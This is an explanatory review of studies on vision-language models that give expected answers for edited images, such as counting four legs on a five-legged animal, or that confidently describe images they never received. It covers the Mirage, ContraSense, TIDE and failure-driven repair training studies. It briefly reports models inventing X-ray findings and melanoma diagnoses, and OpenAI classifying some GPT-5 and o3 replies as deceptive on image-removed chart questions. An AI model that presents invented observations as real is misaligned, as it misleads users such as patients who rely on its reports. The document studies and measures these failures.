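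Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, the models chose the usual number 39.1% of the time and one of the other two wrong numbers 11.4% of the time. The usual number made up 77% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. The results were similar when the models had to supply the number themselves.

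The models also gave the usual number more often when parts were missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%). Overlooking parts would produce the opposite pattern. The errors with missing parts are also the clearer case of visual hallucination, because an answer of four legs for a three-legged animal includes a leg that isn't there, much as models' answers in BEAF include objects that have been removed from the image.

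The models also gave the usual number more often when that number rarely varies in real life. They did so for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered buildings, and real houses differ in their number of chimneys. Bugs also have more and thinner parts, though, so being harder to count may explain some of the difference.

When a model gives the usual number, its answer still doesn't show whether the expectation came from pictures or text, since models have seen many pictures of four-legged dogs as well as text about them. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids for the test, and on these the models often gave the number suggested by the surrounding cells. That expectation can only have come from the test picture itself.

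### Names and backgrounds

To test the influence of text, Vo and colleagues added text naming the subject. Putting the name above the picture lowered average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. Putting it in the question lowered the average accuracy of two models by 4.75 points, mostly because they did worse on chess pieces. Alzahrani and colleagues instead replaced specific words like "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change. A parrot is easy to recognise without its name, so the picture alone may be enough to trigger the usual answer.

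Removing the background had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of answers giving the usual value fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Only about half of that drop was replaced by correct answers. The rest was replaced by other wrong answers, which rose from about 7% to 27%.

Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts. This raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, perhaps because a leg or feather still reveals the kind of animal.

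### Checking again and using tools

In the tests by Vo and colleagues, asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by 2.70 points, and telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised it by 1.87 points. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be taken as a question about the species, but if that were the main problem, a clear instruction should have solved it. In CounterCount, a warning that some images were altered and that only visible parts count raised accuracy from 49.5% to just 53.8%.

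Vo and colleagues found that letting o4-mini run programs to crop and enlarge pictures helped little overall. Its accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08% on the largest images, but it ran them for only about 30% of the questions. When it did, its accuracy averaged 51.59% across subjects.

That figure doesn't show how well o4-mini would do if it always used tools, because it chose when to use them and the benefit varied greatly. The published percentages imply that it used tools for 72 of the 182 animal questions and got 6 of those right, and that it got none of the other 110 right. It may have needed to enlarge the picture to count the legs correctly, but doing so was rarely enough.

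### How much is weak counting?

The high share of usual values shows that expectation strongly influences the answers, but not that the models would count correctly without it. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini two labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number. The share of usual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. In nearly 79% of cases, o4-mini gave a wrong answer other than the usual one.

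GPT-4.1 improved much more with the same help, from 9.52% to 60.81%. But one of the examples had five legs, and five was the correct answer for 68 of the 91 animals, so some of the gain may come from copying that example.

Another experiment examined the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. But the complete model answered "four" almost every time and was right in 49.71% of cases. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it.

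The classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing instead of the extra leg, since only the images of five-legged animals had been edited. Vo and colleagues also tested the model on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where neither number is more familiar than the other. It got 65.52% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore counts poorly even without a familiar subject, and familiarity might explain only the further drop to 49.71%. Running the same comparison on larger models would help to separate the effect of familiarity from poor counting.

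In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct count was two, but 20% when it was seven or more. Alzahrani and colleagues found no such decline on the ordinary pictures. A model can answer that a spider has eight legs without counting them, so it can be right about an ordinary spider even if it counts poorly.

### Do the edits look wrong?

An extra leg could also be so badly drawn that a reasonable observer would not count it. But after seeing a picture for two seconds, participants in the study by Vo and colleagues counted the legs correctly on 93.75% of the altered animals. With only 0.2 seconds, they were right half of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so people make the same kind of error when they can only glance at a picture.

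Alzahrani and colleagues report 97.5% human accuracy on their altered pictures. They scored the majority answer among 25 people, which can be much more accurate than a typical person's answer. The result shows that the correct answers are clear, but it isn't directly comparable with a single model's score.

Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark each object with a point, counted the legs correctly on 74.36% of the altered animals, so the extra legs must be visible enough for a model to find. The five larger models averaged 2.12% on the same pictures.

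The flags and game boards are further evidence that badly drawn edits are not the main cause of the low accuracy. Programs drew these images with exact lines and shapes, so they have no smudged or half-finished parts, yet accuracy was only 9.25% on flags and 2.26% on game boards. Image size also made little difference, with average accuracy rising from 15.43% for the smallest images to 18.28% for the largest.

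### ContraSense

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a test that covers more than counts. Its pictures show things such as a black banana, a boat in a bathroom and a cat that towers over buildings. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people then removed pictures that didn't match their descriptions and corrected faulty questions, such as one that asked for the colour of "the green tiger".

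Each image has six questions with five options each. They cover the kind of object, its colour, the number of objects, whether an object is unusual, how two objects are related, and which description matches the strangest feature. Lin and colleagues report 4,698 questions and the same number of images, but six questions per image would mean 783 images, which is consistent with the published scores.

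The main score, "Contra-Acc", takes the lowest of the six results for each image. Since each answer is either right or wrong, an image counts only if all six are right, the same rule as HallusionBench's figure accuracy. People scored 96.04% on ContraSense. These are the scores of the eight models:

| Model | Normal images | ContraSense | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.18% | 36.91% | 42.3 |
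| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 80.97% | 35.89% | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 81.74% | 37.55% | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.95% | 54.02% | 37.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.44% | 51.98% | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.72% | 47.13% | 33.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.44% | 52.11% | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.08% | 60.03% | 26.1 |

The last four models are closed, and their scores fall by about 32 points on average. Requiring six correct answers makes the fall look larger than it would on single questions. If GPT-4.1's errors were independent, its two scores would mean that it answered 97.5% and 91.8% of single questions correctly, a difference of less than 6 points.

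The comparison is also weaker than in the leg-counting tests because the normal images are not the originals of the strange ones. Lin and colleagues generated separate pictures of ordinary scenes and asked partly different questions about them. The normal set has a common-sense question in place of the one about the strangest feature. When Lin and colleagues replaced the normal images with random noise, the models still answered the common-sense question correctly more than 95% of the time on average, so models rarely lose credit on it in the normal set.

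Its counterpart in ContraSense can lower the score much more. On a hand-picked subset of questions, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 71.6% of those about the strangest feature. If it did equally well on the full set, it could get all six answers right for at most 71.6% of the images. That one question would then account for more than half of the fall from 86.08%.

Lin and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers gave the object's usual attribute. A model that calls the black banana yellow gets the same score as one that calls it blue, although only "yellow" would suggest that the model relied on memory. ContraSense shows that these models struggle with strange pictures, but it provides less evidence about the cause than the counting tests do.

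### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

All eight models in ContraSense date from 2024 or early 2025, so it can't show whether newer models do better. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72% on their altered pictures, and Grok-4, which scored 17.71%. GPT-5 was about 10 points better than o4-mini, the best of the original five, but more than half of that gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%. It scored only 4.76% on animals. *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) reports four correct answers from that model on simple home-made drawings, including one of a cat with six legs, but four answers are too few to show a general improvement.

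The best evidence on newer models comes from Alzahrani and colleagues, who tested several 2026 models on CounterCount. Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the ordinary pictures right, the most of any model, but only 47.5% of the altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. All three scores on altered pictures are much higher than the 2025 models' 17.05%, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the two tests use different pictures and CounterCount offers four answer options.

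Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what the models can do. Turning it on for four open models, including Gemma-4-31B, raised their average accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

Larger models are not consistently better either. In Vo and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the usual value 67.94% of the time, while the 7B version did so 52.56% of the time. In CounterCount, larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, but the larger Gemma-3 models did worse.

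## The same question with and without its image (Mirage)

Unlike the counting tests, which change a picture, a no-image control removes it, so the right reply is that there is no picture. HallusionBench's no-image questions don't test for this reply, because they can be answered from general knowledge. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) instead uses questions that can't be answered without a picture.

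Mirage defines a mirage as a model describing, without expressing doubt, an image it never received. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, which it defines as adding false details to an input that exists. A mirage is still an unsupported statement about an image, but the final answer can be right. For instance, a model may invent an X-ray with pneumonia when the missing X-ray did show pneumonia.

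### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. The subjects include chest X-rays, birds, floor plans, paintings and licence plates. The model receives only the text of the question. GPT-5 judges whether the reply mentions a missing image or expresses uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that do neither.

The models, from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude 4.5 families, described the absent picture in over 60% of cases on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed the features a real slide of that tissue would show.

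The prompt has a large effect on the mirage rate. Researchers often tell models in evaluations to base their statements on the visual evidence, and most models given such an instruction had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. In the ordinary chat applications, models noticed the missing picture more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the high rates back. The plain questions are a fairer test because that line is false and misleads the model.

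Other missing-image tests give different rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a version of CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI classified 9% of the replies from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. During training, OpenAI had removed content such as images from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting it could not do the task. GPT-5 still wrote a full report on one of Phantom-0's nonexistent chest X-rays, so the training evidently didn't cover every case.

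### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without giving it an image. The prompt said there was one attachment. They ran this test 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart traces (ECGs), brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Replies that diagnosed a disease outnumbered those that said "normal" or gave no diagnosis, though these two were among the most common results. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

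Some skew towards disease is expected, because the prompt asks for a diagnosis and people are more likely to photograph a mole that worries them. It is hard to tell how much of the skew is excessive without a comparison with real pictures sent for diagnosis. Either way, there is a practical danger that a patient whose upload fails could be told they have melanoma.

### The mirage score

To find out how much of a model's benchmark result depends on pictures, Asadi and colleagues define

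mirage score = (accuracy without images) / (accuracy with images).

They calculated it for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six tests. Three tests cover general subjects or video (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The averages ranged from 70% to 80% by model and from 60% to 99% by test, with the medical tests towards the upper end.

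These figures include answers that are right by chance. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 80% of four-option questions right with images and 55% without has a mirage score of 0.69. Random guessing would get 25%, and subtracting this from both figures lowers the score to 30/55, or about 0.55. The problem is worse for yes/no questions like those in VQA-RAD. A model that gets 70% right with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.71, even though it gets no help from the text.

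The table applies the same correction to real results. The accuracies without images come from the counts that Asadi and colleagues published for three of the tests. The last two columns are calculated. Chance accuracy is 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
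| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

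Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep about half of their advantage over guessing, even after the correction. The correction may be too large for a model that sometimes declines to choose an option, because such a model gets fewer answers right by chance.

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores contradict a central claim by Asadi and colleagues, that for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. If that were true, every mirage score would be above 0.5. The counts may come from different runs than the published averages, which could explain the discrepancy. The prompt could also matter, since Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA was higher when the prompt named the test.

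A high mirage score doesn't always indicate a fault in the model or the test. Some medical questions include a patient's history, from which a doctor could also work out a likely diagnosis. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that two open models answered in much the same way with and without the image. GPT-5-mini judged that a person could answer about half of these questions in MedXpertQA from the text alone, but only 2% in VQA-RAD.

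### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. The model cannot take images as input. On ReXVQA's held-out test, it did better than all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

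Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions before this training. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options relate to the answers, as the question-only baseline did on VQA in 2015. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 such examples. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require looking at X-rays, but it doesn't show that the larger models used the same regularities.

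### When models are told to guess

Developers of visual tests often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when told to guess. It did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the warning made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand.

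Mirage suggests that a model which behaves as if it had an image can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. There are simpler explanations. The warning may make GPT-5.1 more cautious, and the added instruction also asks for a reason for the chosen answer, which could itself affect the result. The comparison covers only GPT-5.1. Whatever the cause, a filter based on explicit guessing can miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

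### B-Clean

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for removing guessable questions from an existing test. They run every model in the comparison without images and discard each question that any model answers correctly. They then test the models with images on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

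The models may have answered many of the discarded questions correctly by luck. At least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions, while B-Clean discarded 74% to 77%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule with five models to ten sets of questions. The rule flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from pure guessing. On open questions other than yes/no, where a random guess is rarely right, it flagged 17.5%.

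Removing every question that any model answered correctly without the image also changes how to interpret the scores. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would now score zero, not the chance level. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice, possibly because it often repeated its wrong guesses. With only 240 questions, though, the shortfall could also be due to chance.

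The order of the models changed on two of the three tests. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about 5 questions out of 428, and on MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10 out of 514. Neither lead is large enough to show which model interprets images better. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning, because cleaning with a different group would leave different questions.

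### Does the model ignore a picture it has?

A model that can answer questions without their images may still use the images when it has them, as GPT-5.1 did on MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy was 28 points higher with images, so it must have answered at least 28% of the questions correctly with the images but not without them. With images, it also answered 67.1% of the cleaned questions correctly, though neither it nor the two Gemini models had answered any of those correctly without images.

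Comparing the answers question by question is more informative than comparing two totals. If the answer changes when the image is added, the image probably had an effect. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed its guess. Ben-Levi and colleagues treat matching answers in similar wording as a sign of a mirage but acknowledge that this is only a proxy. For two open models, simple classifiers could partly predict this label from the model's internal activity when it was given the image. On VQA-RAD the classifiers were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% to 62% for a classifier that used only the words of the replies.

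Mirage proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms something like a false picture internally. The paper's classifiers can't confirm this hypothesis, because the label may mix cases where the model ignored the image with cases where the image agreed with the model's guess.

A second picture with a different correct answer removes this ambiguity. For the same reason, the text gave no advantage in NaturalBench's blind test. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) added such pictures to POPE's questions about objects that are present, using an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one so that the right answer became "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50% and Qwen3-VL-32B 35%.

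The models Lan and colleagues tested fell to about chance on POPE without an image. They could not answer the questions from the text alone, but they still failed to check for the object when they had a picture. The rest of the scene probably suggested the object, as in BEAF, where models often reported objects that had been edited out. A no-image control would miss this error, because the misleading evidence is in the picture.

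### Why training barely penalises ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that sees only the question. The difference between their average losses is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains once they also have the image.

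This difference can be very small. In the photographs Goyal and colleagues studied, the answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions starting with "Is there a clock". The uncertainty about such an answer is about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common, so looking at the picture can reduce the average loss on these questions by at most about 0.14 bits.

Training data also rarely include a blank or mismatched image, so the loss has no influence on what the model does with one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question, but they assume this in their derivation and don't demonstrate it. This behaviour could explain the invented diseases, because medical images often end up in collections when they show something abnormal.

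The argument shows that ordinary training does little to rule out a model that ignores images, but not that training produces one. The benefit of using the image also varies greatly between subjects. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on ten sets of questions with and without images. The average gain in accuracy from the image ranged from 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM to 0.773 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents.

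The smallest gains depend heavily on the test's setup. Most replies were limited to 128 tokens (pieces of words), which cut long answers short, and on MMMU-Pro the models got only 10% right even with the images. In Asadi and colleagues' counts, Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM. The 0.012 figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a stronger model with room to reason could gain from those images.

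### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose TIDE, a method with two stages. The first stage trains only the connecting layer, so that a question matches its own image better than four other images. The second stage trains small additions to the language model on four versions of every question. The model learns to answer when the image is correct, and to decline when it is black, a wrong image from the same domain, or a wrong image from another domain.

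They trained on 3,000 questions and tested on 1,000 others. GPT-5.5 judged the replies with the help of a caption of the image that the model had actually received. A reply to a black or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what was really there. Across 15 training runs on ten different models, the mirage rate on these images fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. These are the averages for four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

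| Image supplied | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Failure to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated mirages for black images but helped much less when the wrong image looked like the right one. To decline in that case, a model has to notice that this particular X-ray doesn't show what the question asks about. The last row shows the downside of the training, which varied widely between runs. In one run on InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model failed to answer 44.3% of the questions that came with the correct image, and its accuracy on them dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

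The absolute mirage rates are probably too high. On a sample of 420 replies, weighted to represent the whole set, the rate was 39.0% according to the judge and 24.6% according to human annotators. Training lowered the rate considerably by both measures.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate depended on which examples were used to retrain it. The rate in this experiment was 44.7% at the start. Training on correct images alone raised it to 96.4%, which fits the argument that ordinary training does nothing to discourage mirages. Adding black images stopped the mirages for black images, but the rate was still 91.6% for both kinds of wrong image. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images gave an overall rate of 77.3%. Training on all four versions of each question lowered the overall rate to 6.1%.

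That last figure comes from the second stage alone. Adding the first stage gave 6.0% and raised the share of valid questions the model failed to answer from 22.2% to 29.2%. The theoretical argument motivated the first stage, but on this model nearly all of the benefit came from teaching it to decline when shown black or wrong images.

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and check the image first. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate copy of CLIP to measure how well parts of the image match the question, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Unlike training, this kind of check can't change the answer. Without the check, 14 models answered 76% to 100% of questions with a black or wrong image. The check let 10% of them through. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best detectors had about as few mirages as the trained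 model, but the trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4%, compared with 38.4% and 40.2% for two of the detectors).

Learning to decline did not make the model better at reading edited images. On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's item accuracy was 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after, and the share of questions it answered correctly for every version of the image went from 20.2% to 22.6%. Both changes are within sampling error. The trained model declined 118 of the 1,129 items. Of those, 80 had no image, and HallusionBench counts declining as correct when there is no image.

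## Training on minimal pairs (verified failure-driven repair)

Contrast pairs can also be used to train models. If a model trained on them gets more pairs right, it may have learned to use the picture better, or it may have learned something about the pairs. To try to distinguish these explanations, Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, collected pairs that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, had failed, trained the model on them, and tested it in several ways.

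As in MME, each pair has one image and two yes/no questions with opposite answers, so only the claim varies. The examples below come from the training data. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the untrained model got at least one answer wrong, according to the stored labels.

| Type | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | Is there a lamp? | Is there a picture? | 14.2% |
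| Attribute | Is there a white drape? | Is there a purple drape? | 25.9% |
| Spatial relation | Is there a car above a skateboard? | Is there a car below a skateboard? | 53.7% |
| Counting | Is there exactly one toilet? | Are there exactly six toilets? | 6.7% |
| Negation | Is there a toaster to the left of a knife? | Is there no toaster to the left of a knife? | 10.7% |

### Wrong labels among the failures

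A program generated 2.5 million such pairs, 500,000 of each type, from the annotations of COCO and GQA. The model failed 22.2% of them. One of the two researchers checked 100 failures by hand, 20 of each type. Only 45 were clear errors by the model, while 37 had wrong stored labels and 18 were ambiguous. Wrong labels were most common for object existence and attributes, the types closest to visual hallucination, where they affected 19 of 40 pairs.

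Selecting failures concentrates label errors, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a model gives the true answer 95% of the time. It will be marked wrong on about 48 items with correct labels and about 48 with wrong ones, so about half of its recorded failures are correct answers. In Qi and Wang's data, the researcher disagreed with the stored labels on 16.6% of pairs drawn regardless of failure, but on 37 of 82 (45%) of the audited failures that were not ambiguous. An audit of randomly chosen items can therefore find few label errors even when they are common among the items that separate good models from each other, as Neuhaus and Hein's corrections to POPE also suggest.

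Qi and Wang filtered the failures with three other models, Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model answered every question from the image without seeing the stored label, and could reply "uncertain". Qi and Wang kept a pair only if at least two of the models agreed with the label on both questions. They kept 33.1% of the 45,430 failures.

On the 100 audited pairs, the judges let through only 1 of the 37 wrong labels but discarded 15 of the 45 real errors. In 12 of those 15, the majority contradicted a correct label, so the filter tends to remove mistakes that several models share. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because Qi and Wang used the same 100 pairs to calibrate them.

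### Results by type

Qi and Wang trained the model on 12,000 verified failures, a method they call verified failure-driven repair. The model learned to answer first and then state the fact, as in "No, there is one toilet, not six." They also trained it on an equal number of ordinary tasks, which helped it keep its other abilities. For most of these, the target was the model's reply from before this training. The training adjusted small additions to the language model and left the vision encoder and connecting layer unchanged.

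They measured pair accuracy on two sets with new images. One has 1,500 verified failures like those in training. The other, which they call the gold test, has 747 pairs drawn regardless of failure. One researcher labelled these without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Type | Held-out failures, after | Same pairs, black image | Gold test, before | Gold test, after |
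|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 76.3% | 30.3% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Attribute | 66.1% | 38.3% | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| Spatial relation | 93.0% | 28.8% | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Counting | 90.0% | 76.6% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Negation | 88.9% | 63.7% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| All | 82.8% | 47.5% | 87.4% | 92.4% |

The untrained model got 10.0% of the held-out failures right, rather than 0%, because the test's instruction differs slightly from the one used to find the failures.

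The rise from 10.0% to 82.8% greatly overstates the improvement. On the gold test the model gained 5 points, or about 37 pairs. It gained about 45 pairs on spatial relations, lost about 13 on negation, and gained about 6 across the other three types. Object existence improved by only one pair in 147 and attributes by three or four in 150. The model already did well on both, which left little room to improve, but the training hardly fixes the problem of invented objects. When the model wrote free descriptions for the AMBER benchmark, the share of mentioned objects that were invented went from 8.2% to 8.0% in the one run tested.

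Most of the spatial gain came from "above" and "below", where pair accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. Since the vision encoder did not change, its output must already have contained what the model needed for these pairs. The model learned to use that information, but some of the gain may also come from learning the labeling convention for "above". That convention is not obvious, since the researcher could not answer 153 of the 372 spatial pairs considered for the gold test and gave the same answer to both questions in another 68.

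### Answers hidden in the wording

As a question-only baseline, Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers on the text of the training questions. The classifiers got both answers right for 73.2% of the held-out failure pairs, less than 10 percentage points below the trained vision-language model.

Some clues to the answer are easy to find in the wording of the questions. The generator uses the singular only in questions about exactly one object, so answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones solves 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs. For negation, the classifiers reached 93.7% because almost all the failures concern objects that are present. The right answer to a question like "Is there no toaster?" is therefore almost always "no", which can be guessed without the picture.

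The black-image control tests whether the vision-language model learned such clues too. Qi and Wang replaced each picture with a black one of the same size and scored the answers against the original labels. Pair accuracy was 1.9% before training and 47.5% after.

For questions about object existence, the training introduced a new kind of visual hallucination. Getting a pair "right" requires answering "yes" to one of its questions, and the model did so for at least 30.3% of the pairs even though the picture was entirely black. Selecting failures as training data seems to be the cause. On a second set of held-out failures, the rate was 35.3% for one run of the trained model, but 3.3% for a version trained on verified pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed on them.

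To check whether the trained model still uses a real picture, Qi and Wang separately examined the 244 gold pairs that the text classifiers got wrong. The wording of these pairs suggests the wrong answer, so a model that relies on it loses points.

On the spatial pairs in this subset, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 97.5%, which is strong evidence that the spatial gain depends on the picture. But across all five types, accuracy on the subset fell from 84.8% to 82.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. On the other 503 pairs, where the wording helps, accuracy rose from about 89% to 97%, as inferred from the published figures. Outside spatial relations, the model therefore improved where the wording helps but got worse where it misleads.

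### What a set of failures leaves out

A test made only of a model's failures can't reveal questions that the model got right before training and gets wrong afterward. Negation is the clearest case. After training, accuracy was 88.9% on the held-out negation failures, but on the gold test's negation questions it fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The whole drop came from questions about absent objects, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. Only 146 of the 2,400 negation pairs used in training were about absent objects. Such questions are equally rare among the held-out negation failures but make up half of the negation questions in the gold test.

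These errors matter for hallucination because answering "no" to "Is there no toaster?" about a kitchen without one amounts to claiming that there is a toaster.

The damage was much worse when Qi and Wang trained on failures that the judges had not checked. The model still got 76.0% of the held-out failures right, but its gold accuracy fell to 80.8%, below the untrained model's, and it got only 4.0% of negations about absent objects right. HallusionBench, NaturalBench and POPE with corrected labels did not reveal this damage. The model's scores on them were within 0.7 points of those of the version trained on verified failures, probably because too few of their questions are negated.

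Selecting failures over other verified pairs for training helped little on the gold test. Pairs drawn regardless of failure gave 92.0%, compared with 92.8% for verified failures in the matching run, a difference within sampling error. The gap was larger on held-out failures, at 8.5 points.

The score on failures was also a poor guide for choosing between training methods, because the method with the highest score produced a model that invents more objects. When Qi and Wang trained with bare "yes" and "no" answers, the model got 84.0% of the held-out failures right, more than with full sentences. But on POPE with corrected labels, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 92.4% to 81.3%. When they left the ordinary tasks out of training, the model got 84.1% of the failures right, but a third of its "yes" answers on POPE were about objects that were not there.

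The gold test also has weaknesses. One person provided all its labels. Its questions come from the same generator, so the text classifiers still get 67.3% of its pairs right.

### New wording and new photographs

Rewording the questions tests whether the model learned the task or the generator's phrases. On the held-out failures, the trained model's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%, and on the spatial ones from 92.9% to 76.8%. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 25.1%. Part of that rise comes from new numbers in the counting questions, but some is expected because Qi and Wang chose pairs that the untrained model failed in one particular wording, and it was close to undecided on some of them.

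Paraphrasing lowered the trained model's score on the gold test's spatial pairs from 96.8% to 87.3%, but most of the gain over the untrained model's 62.0% remained.

The improvement from training did not carry over to some new photographs. What'sUp includes 103 photographs of one object under another, such as a scarf under a table. The untrained model correctly accepted "under" and rejected "on" for 84.5% of them, but the trained model did so for only 26.4%. For 70.3% of the photographs, the trained model accepted both "under" and "on".

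The model could still see the arrangement. When Qi and Wang asked about "below" and "above", the words used in training, it answered correctly for 99.6% of the same photographs. It also chose the correct caption from four options every time. None of the training pairs contained the word "under".

The trained model also got worse at comparing two images. The test shows the model two pictures that differ in one spatial relation and asks which one matches a caption, then asks the same for the opposite caption. The share of groups with both choices right fell from 74.3% to 49.6%. The trained model chose the same picture for both captions in nearly half of the groups, up from 23%. When it chose different pictures, it was right about 96% of the time, as before.

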